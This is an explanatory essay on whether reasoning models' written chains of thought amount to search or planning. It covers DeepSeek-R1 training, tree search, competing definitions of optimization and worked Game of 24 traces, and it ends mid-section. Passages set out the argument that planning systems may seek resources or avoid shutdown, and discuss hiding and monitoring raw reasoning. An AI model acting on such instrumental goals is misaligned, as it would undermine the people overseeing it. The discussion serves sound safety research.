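# When does chain-of-thought reasoning count as planning against an objective?

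## What is a reasoning model, and why might its written reasoning be planning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to become widely known. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its training method. Users cannot turn off the written reasoning on some of the strongest models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

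Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and one complete chain, from question to answer, is a trace. In traces, the model often proposes a way to solve the problem, finds fault with it and proposes another. That looks much like planning, in the sense of choosing actions by working out beforehand what they would lead to. Whether it is planning matters because one of the oldest arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous is about systems that plan.

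### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, write the probability of a whole passage $x$ of $n$ tokens as a product of these single steps, with $\theta$ standing for the network's parameters:

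$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x[i] \mid x[1], \ldots, x[i-1])$$

This procedure never deletes tokens. When the model "goes back" to an earlier point in its trace, it writes a new attempt after the failed one, which stays in its context.

The text also works as memory. A network has a fixed number of layers, and information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model writes and then reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. Reasoning traces otherwise "really are just text", as the programmer Armin Ronacher puts it. The model writes markers around its reasoning, and the software uses them to separate the reasoning from the answer.

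Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. From 2022 on, people got ordinary language models to produce them by showing a few worked examples, or just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Those chains were short and linear. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a short chain as a limited series of steps, each leading to the next and none visited twice. A long chain has many more steps, can branch from one step into several continuations, and can return to an earlier step.

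### Training on correct answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public account of how a model comes to write long chains of thought. The researchers started with a base model that had learned to predict the text of web pages and e-books, and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. They gave it no examples of good reasoning, and instructed it only to write a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own tags.

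For every question the model wrote 16 separate outputs. A rule-based checker rewarded an output if its final answer was right, and also if it kept to the format. The training algorithm then compared each output with the other 15. If $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs reach the right answer and earn 1 point, the others earn 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. The increase applies to the whole of a correct output, including any false starts.

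Guo and colleagues repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. During this training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often, and in a trace from around then it stops partway through some algebra and starts again from the original equation.

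Reinforcement learning may have drawn some of this behavior out of the base model rather than created it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training data included a significant number of web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may already have seen a fair amount of reasoning. As a check, they ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from August 2024, before o1. It reached 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't depend on copying an earlier reasoning model, though a base model could also have learned to reconsider from ordinary human text, which contains plenty of examples of people reconsidering.

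The released version of DeepSeek-R1 had additional training. Its developers first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for sticking to one language and, later, rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. This training accounts for some of the readable, human-sounding style of its traces.

The reasoning reward never required the model to compare options or to base its answer on a comparison. Guo and colleagues deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. If real searching produces more right answers, this training will strengthen it. But it will also strengthen a trace that only sounds like searching, as long as the network reaches the right answer some other way.

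An invented example shows the difficulty. The Game of 24 is a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoning model might write:

> I'll start with the two closest to 24 together. 13 + 9 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22. 22 + 10 − 4 = 28, which is too high. 22 + 4 − 10 = 16, which is too low. I don't see a way from here. Wait, maybe I should subtract instead. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. So the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

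This appears to contain two options, an evaluation of the first, and a return to the start. A sceptic could say that the network had selected subtraction before it produced any text, or that "wait" appears because it tended to occur in rewarded traces. We can't tell from the text alone which reading is correct.

### Two things called search

Running the search in a separate program is a way to make a language model search that leaves no such doubt. Yao and colleagues did this for the Game of 24 with GPT-4, which predates reasoning models. Their program prompts the model for several possible first steps, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left 4, 4, 10)", then prompts it three times to rate each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible. It keeps the five best positions, discards the rest and repeats the process for the second and third steps. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary chain-of-thought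 prompting and 74% with the program. In about 60% of the ordinary chains, the first step already made it impossible to reach 24, and GPT-4 didn't usually go back to try another.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, is a more elaborate program of the same kind. It grows a tree of partial solutions, estimates how promising each one is, and mostly explores the branches that have done well so far. Guo and colleagues tried it for DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned it. There are far more possible continuations at each point in a text than in a chess game. When they capped how far each node could extend, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and the second network, meant to judge partial answers, was hard to train. They added that others might succeed, and *DeepSearch* (2025) has since built tree search into reinforcement learning, with nodes of 256 tokens and a tree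 up to about 64 nodes deep.

With programs like these, anyone who reads the code can see that the system holds several candidates, scores them and discards the low scorers. A reasoning model working alone has no such code around it. The sampler draws one token at a time, as it does for any text, so any search has to happen in the written text or inside the network. This makes it harder to tell whether a single long chain of thought is planning, and that is the case in dispute.

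The two can also be combined. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one trace per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 traces and picked the best. The company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a version called o1-ioi wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of each problem in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A program outside the model then grouped the solutions by behaviour, scored the groups and chose 50 to submit. This earned 213 points, compared with 156 for 50 random picks.

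Its successor o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal line, without the hand-built machinery. OpenAI noticed that o3 did part of that machinery's work within a single trace, where it would write a slow but reliable solution, write a fast one, and compare their outputs. OpenAI still did some selection from outside, sampling 1,024 solutions per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most computation.

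Some systems still use an outside program to organise a reasoning model's work. The pipeline in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) runs its reasoning models in a loop that generates solutions and repeatedly refines them. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode that does more model work for each answer, but its developer guide doesn't explain how that work is organised. A good answer from a commercial system is therefore weak evidence about what a single trace can do.

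### The mistake about o1

When o1 appeared, many people assumed it used tree search. Rumours had circulated about an OpenAI project called Q*, and Noam Brown, a researcher known for his work on search, was leading a team there. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with three of o1's researchers, introduced the model as a merger of language models with AlphaGo-style learning. OpenAI had also published a graph in which accuracy rose smoothly with the computation spent per question, as one would expect if the model used the extra computation to search a wider tree.

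Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, was among those who guessed this at first. He supposed that o1 had learned from rewards for each step of reasoning, and that a verifier chose among possible next steps as it ran. Late in 2024 he argued the opposite in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. In this account, o1 writes one long chain, and it learned to reason this way through large-scale reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Even the graph can be produced without tree search, by sampling many traces, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

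Lambert was reasoning from hints, but later evidence supports him. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes o1 as improving its solutions "over the course of a single sample", and presents the sampling and ranking as additions for o1-ioi. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained without tree search, scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. This doesn't quite settle how OpenAI trained o1. A reader commented on Lambert's post that developers could run a search during training, write the result as one chain that includes a wrong turn, and train the model to imitate it.

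Lambert also remarks that reinforcement learning is itself a kind of search, because it tries many outputs and strengthens the ones that earn reward. But the training program does this search, and the model it produces may not search at all, just as evolution is a kind of search that produced ferns, which don't search.

### Why the label matters

The argument that planning against an objective is dangerous runs roughly as follows. A system that searches through plans and carries out whichever scores highest on some objective will carry out a harmful plan whenever one scores highest. Objectives that people write down or train into a system tend to leave out things people care about, and the more thoroughly the system searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores well at the expense of those things. Some intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, also help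 achieve many objectives, so a system can cause harm without having a malicious goal.

The argument applies to products people use every day if a reasoning model's trace is a search of this kind. If the trace only resembles such a search, the argument may fail, or may apply to something the trace doesn't show.

### Who can read the traces

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, run it and read every token it writes. Users can no longer do this with most proprietary models. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start and showed users a model-written summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage and safety. It wanted to monitor an unaltered chain for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the chain on what users should see. Two years later, OpenAI's developer API still does not return GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning text.

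Anthropic also shows less of its models' reasoning than it once did. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a 2025 guide for developers. The company's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude Fable 5.2 returns even a summary only if the developer asks for one, and a different model writes that summary.

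Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning when we want to find out whether a model searches. We need to count the attempts it abandoned and see what it wrote just before abandoning them. Anthropic says that its summaries keep the key ideas, and they may well do so, but even a good summary is likely to leave out these details.

This affects which models researchers can study. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared the readability of reasoning from the company's own models and from outside models. The outside models chosen were ones that give access to the full chain: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All three date from 2025. Outsiders have examined the reasoning of the strongest 2026 models least, and results from older or smaller models may not carry over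 to them.

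## What would have to be true for a process to count as search or planning?

Readers can't conclude much from a complete trace until they have decided what planning would look like in it. Computer scientists, psychologists and AI safety researchers have all tried to define search or planning, but their definitions classify even ordinary programs differently. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters a little at a time, counts as search under only some of them.

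Four more systems are useful for comparing the definitions: a standard route-finding algorithm called A*, a chess program that examines thousands of positions before each move, a thermostat, and a neural network that labels photographs.

### Trying out actions before taking them

In classical AI, a search problem is a list of parts, which Poole and Mackworth (2023) set out in *State Spaces*, a section of their textbook. There is a set of states, one of which is the start, and a set of actions available in each state. An action function takes a state and an action and returns the new state. A goal test picks out the states that satisfy the goal, and a quality criterion settles whether any route to the goal will do or only the cheapest. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, writes the core of this as a start state $s_0$, a successor function $\mathcal{O}$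 that maps each state to the set of states one move away, and a goal test $\mathcal{G}$:

$$(s_0, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{G}), \qquad \mathcal{O}: S \to 2^S, \qquad \mathcal{G}: S \to \{\text{True}, \text{False}\}$$

The Game of 24 fits this well. A state is the collection of numbers still available, and an action replaces two of them with their sum, product, difference or quotient. If the starting numbers are 2, 8, 12 and 13, subtracting 12 from 13 leaves 1, 2 and 8, adding 1 and 2 leaves 3 and 8, and multiplying those gives 24, which passes the goal test. At the start there are six pairs of numbers and six ways to combine each pair, since subtraction and division can go in either order. That makes 36 first moves, 18 second moves for each of those, and 6 last moves for each of those, or 3,888 paths in all.

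An algorithm solves such a problem by extending paths from the start. In *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, from the same textbook, the program keeps a frontier, a set of partial paths that might still lead to the goal. It removes one path and checks whether it ends at the goal. If it doesn't, the program adds to the frontier each path that extends it by one move.

A* always picks the path with the lowest value of $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the length of the path so far and $h$ is an estimate of the length remaining. For a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, $g$ could be the miles driven and $h$ the straight-line distance left. If the path runs into a long detour, its $f$ rises until an older path has the lowest value, and A* resumes from there. With a perfect estimate, A* could reach the goal without returning to an older path, and it would still be a search.

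In this tradition, planning is "the process of finding a sequence of actions to achieve a goal", as *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of the textbook's second edition, defines it. Another chapter, *Searching for Solutions*, adds that the agent does this in a model of the world before it has to act. A thermostat doesn't plan in this sense because it has no such model. Gradient descent goes from one setting of the parameters to another, and these resemble states and moves, but it follows one path without storing any others, and its user wants only the final setting. The scheme has to be extended to cover a chess program, because the opponent chooses every second move.

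Psychologists describe human planning in a similar way. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as making a decision by mentally simulating the outcomes of possible courses of action and selecting the course with the highest expected value. The simulated futures form a decision tree. If a person makes $N$ decisions with $K$ options each, the tree contains $K^N$ sequences, so five decisions with ten options each give 100,000. Experiments suggest that people drop unpromising branches early and look only a limited number of steps ahead. In one model, people simulate a few steps and then use habit to estimate how good the resulting position is.

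Planning can be hard to tell apart from habit, meaning a tendency to repeat whatever earned a reward in similar situations, by looking at behaviour. In the two-step task, a widely used experiment, a person makes a first choice that usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another. They then choose from that pair and may win money. If they win after an occasional transition, a person acting from habit will repeat the first choice, while a person using a model of the task should switch, because the other first choice leads to that pair more often. The original experiment found a mixture of the two patterns. Some researchers later argued that a more sophisticated kind of habit learning could produce the planner's pattern, and others argued that planning with a mistaken idea of the task could produce the habitual one.

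Kuperwajs and colleagues see it as a core difficulty of their field that psychologists can't observe planning directly and have to infer it from choices. A reasoning model's trace looks like the record psychologists lack, but it is one only if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

### Inside the system or in its behaviour

AI safety researchers came to this question because they worried that training, which searches for a network that does well, might find one that itself runs a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system.

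The definition concerns only structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no algorithm, and the optimizer is the person who designed it. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers don't generally optimize anything themselves. Gradient descent and planning algorithms qualify, as does TreeQN, a learning agent with a tree search built into its network's computation.

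Hubinger and colleagues would count a system that searches through finished outputs without simulating the future, but not one that pursues a target without comparing options. Abram Demski thought this too narrow, and in *Selection vs Control* (2019) he split optimization into two clusters. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try any option and get feedback on it. Trying a bad option wastes only time, because only the final output counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, acts along a single path. The missile repeatedly senses and steers, and every turn changes which turns are open to it later. To judge how well it steers, an observer has to imagine the other paths it might have flown.

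A thermostat is a simple controller. A guided missile is a harder case for the 2019 definition from Hubinger and colleagues. It can model where its target is going and compute a course from formulas, but if it never compares courses, it has no goal in their sense. A chess program combines control and selection. Playing the game is control because every move counts, and the program picks each move by selection, evaluating many continuations that it will never play. Demski regards a search inside a controller as the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

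The boundary between selection and control isn't sharp. Demski considers whether selection requires perfect feedback, and rejects this because chess programs clearly select while relying on rough estimates of positions. A good search also has to choose which option to evaluate next, and since every evaluation takes computing time, that choice is itself a control problem.

When a model works through a puzzle in its chain of thought, a bad attempt uses up some tokens but does little other harm, because only the final answer is rewarded. This is close to selection, although the model can't erase the attempt, and what it has already written affects what it writes next. An agent that reasons, deletes a file and then reasons again is more like the chess program. It can't undo the deletion, so any selection has to happen in the reasoning between actions.

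Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system by its behaviour, whatever its internal structure. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, minimising $(x^2 - 2)^2$. From $x = 1$, with a step size of 0.001, the first step moves $x$ to 1.004. If someone overwrites $x$ with 3 while the program is running, the next step moves it to 2.916, and it continues down towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after interference like that.

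By this standard, a growing tree and a room with a working thermostat are optimizing systems, but a network that identifies faces is not. A bottle with its cap on is not one either, because water that gets outside has no tendency to go back in.

To apply Flint's definition to traces, someone could put a wrong sum into the middle of the reasoning and see whether the model still reaches 24. Recovery would be good evidence that the model is robust but weaker evidence of search, because the model might recover by comparing several ways forward or just by habitually rechecking its sums, and either could satisfy Flint's definition.

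### Search without a list of candidates

Many people who argue about search picture a process that generates options and discards most of them. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses the word for a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best one. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replies that people mostly don't search this way, and that good algorithms don't either.

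Wentworth's example is planning a trip to the grocery store. Free time is scarce, so the shopper starts by looking for a gap in the calendar. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours the end of the day. The choice of shop can wait until last, since there will probably be one nearby. The shopper works through these constraints instead of imagining dozens of complete trips and rating them. Similarly, A* plans a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by working out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, rather than by comparing complete routes. It uses an estimate of the remaining distance to help decide which places to explore next.

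Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output. It takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. Because the goal is an input, the same process can work on other goals. It can also call itself on part of a problem, such as getting to Sacramento as part of a trip to Seattle.

*Searching for Search* (Kees and janus, 2022) similarly describes search as shrinking a large space of possibilities down to one solution that meets some criterion. Finding one solution among $2^N$ candidates takes $N$ bits of optimization, which a process can get by checking candidates one at a time or by changing the problem. For example, chess masters remember common groups of pieces as single units, and a player can look for threats first, since any successful plan has to deal with them. A process that works this way might never refer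 to the full target while working on one part.

The Game of 24 shows roughly how much this can save. Picking out one path among 3,888 takes nearly 12 bits. Suppose a player with 2, 8, 12 and 13 notices that 24 = 8 × 3 and sets out to make 3 from the other three numbers. There are only 108 ways to combine those, so the observation has supplied about 5 of the 12 bits before the player tries any combinations.

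In the comments on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objected that this broad definition seems to include matrix inversion, which solves a large class of curve-fitting problems by computing the best answer directly. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals, though one proposal can be enough. For example, an experienced problem-solver may think of a single method, judge that it will work and go ahead. This still counts as search because they could have judged that it wouldn't work.

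Leon Lang asked in the same discussion whether the generating and discarding of candidates was just hidden, as when a map program finds open shops by going through a database. Wentworth answered that generating and discarding is fine for a small subproblem, but that most of the work is in breaking a big problem into small ones. That seems right for grocery trips, and it means that someone who looks only for rejected candidates may miss how the problem was broken down, which is the larger part of the search.

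### Making a plan and acting on it

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines agentic planning to identify the AI systems to which arguments about seeking power apply. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans for achieving its objectives, and then carries them out. The model represents how actions cause outcomes, and the system selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. For example, a person engages in agentic planning when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it.

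Carlsmith doesn't require a system to plan by any particular mechanism. The criteria don't have to form an explicit objective function, and here Carlsmith deliberately departs from Hubinger and colleagues. The objectives may also differ from one circumstance to another. The system only has to come close enough to the pattern that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. AlphaZero and MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go, qualify, but thermostats don't. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, because it wasn't clear how far AlphaStar represents the consequences of those strategies.

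A reasoning trace can contain many plans without being an instance of agentic planning. If someone asks a model like GPT-3 for an excellent business plan, it will write one, but this isn't by itself agentic planning. The model would have to produce the plan in order to select outputs that promote its objectives.

### Where the definitions disagree

The writers rule on many of the five systems themselves, and their wording implies an answer for the others:

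| Definition | A* | Chess program | Thermostat | Gradient descent | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical search (Poole and Mackworth) | Yes | Yes, with an extension for opponents | No | No | No |
| Human planning (Kuperwajs and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not in general |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Selection | Control with selection inside | Control | Selection | Control, if either |
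| Optimizing system (Flint) | Depends on what gets disturbed | Yes, if it wins from most positions | Yes, with its room | Yes | No |
| Broad search (Kees and janus; Wentworth) | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Apparently not |
| Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | Yes, if the system follows the route | Yes | No | No | No |

Gradient descent is the hardest case to classify. It repeatedly improves a candidate according to an objective, which meets Hubinger and colleagues' criterion, but it doesn't predict the consequences of acting in the world. A thermostat counts as a controller or an optimizing system because it reliably reaches its target, but it fails any definition that requires comparing options.

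The image classifier does badly even though, in a sense, it compares options. It computes a score for every label and outputs the highest, and a language model does much the same with every token in its vocabulary. Sharon grants that the rules for picking the next token amount to a local search policy, but these rules compare tokens by likelihood and have little capacity to check whether a line of reasoning is making progress. If ranking by likelihood were enough, every sentence a language model has written would be the product of a search, and there would be no separate question about reasoning models. A useful definition therefore needs the score to measure how well a candidate does on an objective.

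### Is search too vague to look for?

Kees and janus wrote their essay while trying to find search inside language models, and concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". They complain that experiments usually test something narrower than the idea behind them. For example, a researcher testing whether a network considers candidates has to look for them in some particular form. If none turn up, the network may still represent candidates in another form, or it may be working on constraints instead.

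Positive results are also hard to interpret. Researchers have trained simple detectors on AlphaZero's internal activations to predict concepts such as king safety. As Kees and janus point out, such a detector might be responding to something correlated with king safety, like the number of pieces on the board. Even a network that does represent king safety might use it in an unexpected way.

Search also may not be the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

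These are good reasons not to treat "does it search?" as a single yes-or-no question. They count less against narrower questions, such as whether a trace contains two candidates for the same step, which a reader can check, or whether changing an evaluation changes the choice, which an experimenter can test.

### Six criteria

Taking the definitions apart yields six conditions that a process can meet or fail separately:

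1. Alternatives: the process considers more than one candidate for the same choice. The candidates can be whole solutions, single steps or ways of dividing up the problem, and they can come one after another.
2. Scoring: it assesses candidates against an objective. A test that a candidate passes or fails is enough.
3. Lookahead: it works out the state that an action would lead to, one or more steps ahead, before settling on the action.
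4. Backtracking: it abandons a line of reasoning and resumes from an earlier point. In a trace, a fresh attempt from that point counts.
5. Decisive use: the assessment determines which option it chooses, so that different scores would have led to a different choice.
6. Fixed target: it scores options against the same objective throughout, which could mean throughout one choice, one trace or everything the system does.

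The first criterion needs care because a count of written alternatives may understate how much searching a model can do. Sourbut's experienced problem-solver considers one method and accepts it, so no alternatives are written down, but would have looked for another if the method had failed. A trace can't show whether the model would have done the same.

The definitions call for different combinations:

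| Definition | Alternatives | Scoring | Lookahead | Backtracking | Decisive use | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical search | Yes | At least a goal test | Yes | Only the ability | Yes | For one problem |
| Human planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For one decision |
| Optimizer | Yes | Yes, by an explicit objective | No | No | Yes | At least for one search |
| Selection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | For one search |
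| Optimizing system | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, in behaviour |
| Broad search | Not of whole plans | Not of whole plans | No | No | The goal must shape the plan | For one goal at a time |
| Agentic planning | In effect | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For one plan |

Few definitions of search or planning require backtracking, though it is probably the first thing people notice in a reasoning model's trace. A classical search algorithm must be able to resume from a stored path, but it may rarely do so if its estimates are good. A trace that contains "wait" twenty times therefore isn't necessarily closer to planning than one that never contains it. The restarts might only mean that the model is bad at judging where to begin.

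Decisive use, meaning that the evaluation affects the choice, matters far more. Every definition of search or planning based on how a choice is made includes it in some form, because an evaluation that changes nothing isn't part of making the choice. It's also the hardest criterion to check by reading the chain of thought.

The sixth criterion varies most in scope. An A* program must keep the same destination until it finds a route, but can then take a new one. Wentworth treats this flexibility as the mark of general-purpose search, and Carlsmith allows for objectives that change with circumstances. Requiring the objective to stay the same across situations is much stronger, and how far the danger argument relies on that requirement is a separate question.

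### Two ways to make 24

The following invented trace for 2, 8, 12 and 13 meets the first five criteria, if its words mean what they appear to mean:

> I could start with 12 × 2 = 24 or with 13 − 12 = 1. The first would leave 8, 13 and 24. Then I'd need 8 and 13 to cancel out, but they're 5 apart. I could do 24 ÷ 8 = 3, but 3 and 13 only make 39, 16 or 10. This looks like a bad start, so I'll go back to 2, 8, 12 and 13. The second start would leave 1, 2 and 8. 2 × 8 + 1 = 17 is too low, but 1 + 2 = 3 leaves 3 and 8, and 3 × 8 = 24. So I'll begin with 13 − 12, and the answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12).

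The trace considers two candidates for the first move. For each, it computes which numbers would be left and checks whether they could make 24. It rejects 12 × 2, returns to the original four numbers, and takes the other move because that one turned out to work.

The "because" is the least certain part. As with the earlier trace for 4, 9, 10 and 13, the network may have chosen its first move before it wrote anything, which would be latent planning if it planned that move in its internal activations. An experimenter could learn more than a reader by rewriting the middle of the trace so that 12 × 2 seems to succeed, then letting the model continue. If the model still answers with 13 − 12, it may have ignored the written evaluation, or it may have noticed the false arithmetic, so one such test wouldn't be conclusive.

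The same answer can come from a trace with almost nothing in it:

> 13 − 12 = 1. 1 + 2 = 3. 3 × 8 = 24. So the answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12).

This contains no second candidate, no assessment of a first move and no return to an earlier point. It states results only for steps it is already taking. The last sum does confirm that the result is 24, which amounts to a goal test on a single option. The model might have remembered the solution, made a lucky first move or done all the searching in its activations.

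Adding one remark at the beginning makes the short trace harder to classify:

> 24 = 8 × 3, so I need to make 3 from 2, 12 and 13. 2 + 13 = 15, and 15 − 12 = 3.

The trace still has only one candidate at each step, so Vendrov wouldn't call it a search. Wentworth could, because the model has turned its goal into a smaller one and then solved that. The first criterion alone wouldn't cover what is purposeful about this trace, and the scoring criterion covers it only to the extent that the model checks its result against the 3 it needs.

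None of these traces tests the sixth criterion much, because the rules of the puzzle supply the target. A model can still change the target. If it wrote "2 × 13 − 12 ÷ 8 = 24.5, which is close enough", it would have used every number once and done the arithmetic correctly, but it would have replaced the goal of making 24 with getting near it.

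## Do reasoning models generate options, score them and backtrack?

Real traces are longer and untidier than the Game of 24 examples, but they also contain alternatives, written evaluations and returns to earlier points. Ordinary language models write much less of this. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. Another model classified each output by whether it shifted to an alternative point of view. R1's outputs did so about 21 percentage points more often, even after adjusting for their greater length. Outputs from the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so about 38 points more often than those from its conventional counterpart.

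Reasoning models also order their steps differently from non-reasoning models. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) reports that non-reasoning models mostly go straight to carrying out a solution, while reasoning models keep looping between exploring and checking.

All such findings depend on how researchers label the text. The simplest method is to count phrases like "wait", "hold on" and "on second thought". *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses such a list, but describes it as a surface measure that nobody has yet compared with hand-assigned labels. The list includes "actually" and "rather than", which appear in many sentences where nothing is being revised. Labelling by meaning is better, but a passage that introduces a new point of view doesn't always contain another option for the same choice.

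### Four behaviours in Countdown

The best evidence that these behaviours have an effect comes from Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For example, a player given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models on this game with identical reinforcement learning, using 250 steps and four attempts per puzzle. Both models did badly at first. Qwen-2.5-3B began to write much longer answers at around step 30 and finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B finished at about 30%.

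To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours in the models' text: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Verification means checking a result against the puzzle's requirements, which is a form of scoring. Subgoal setting means proposing an intermediate target, and backward chaining means starting from the final target and working towards the given numbers. Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

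The two models differ in other ways, so this correlation could have had many causes. To test whether the behaviours mattered, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama, before the reinforcement learning, on Countdown examples in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen behaviours. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every example displayed the behaviours but ended in a wrong solution. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% with two control datasets that contained no reasoning. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other had a chain of placeholder tokens as long as the real examples.

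So Llama needed a habit of trying, checking and dropping attempts, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen whenever it led to the right answer, but it didn't need good solutions to copy. The placeholder control also rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that longer outputs help regardless of content. However, the experiment is about what makes training work, and the trained model could still write some checks that don't affect its answer.

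When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, verification and backtracking increased during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. The two that declined are the closest to Wentworth's idea of search, in which a planner turns a big problem into smaller ones. Training on Countdown seems to have pushed the model towards trying combinations one after another, which is probably good enough with so few numbers.

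Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing evaluations such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just listed attempts until one reached the target. Such text contains alternatives but hardly any scoring. The model must still be testing its attempts somehow, because it stops at the right one, so looking only for written evaluations would miss this testing.

Models can learn the same behaviours from ordinary text, but not easily. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. They then trained Llama further on documents selected for the four behaviours and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. Training on a control set with few of the behaviours gave limited improvement.

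### Restarting and branching

A classical search can resume from any stored path, not just from the start. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) looked for this behavior in several reasoning models' traces on one mathematics problem, which OpenAI had used to present o1.

The o1 trace jumped between thoughts that didn't follow from each other, repeated steps, and often returned to the same logical points. R1's trace was similar but smoother, and it contained many written evaluations. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking backtracked less often, and when it did, it often returned to the beginning. In one case it solved the problem correctly and then wrote a whole new solution. QwQ also produced several complete solutions in one trace. Xiang and colleagues call this revision, in which the model attempts a full solution and, if that fails, tries another, instead of branching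 at a single step.

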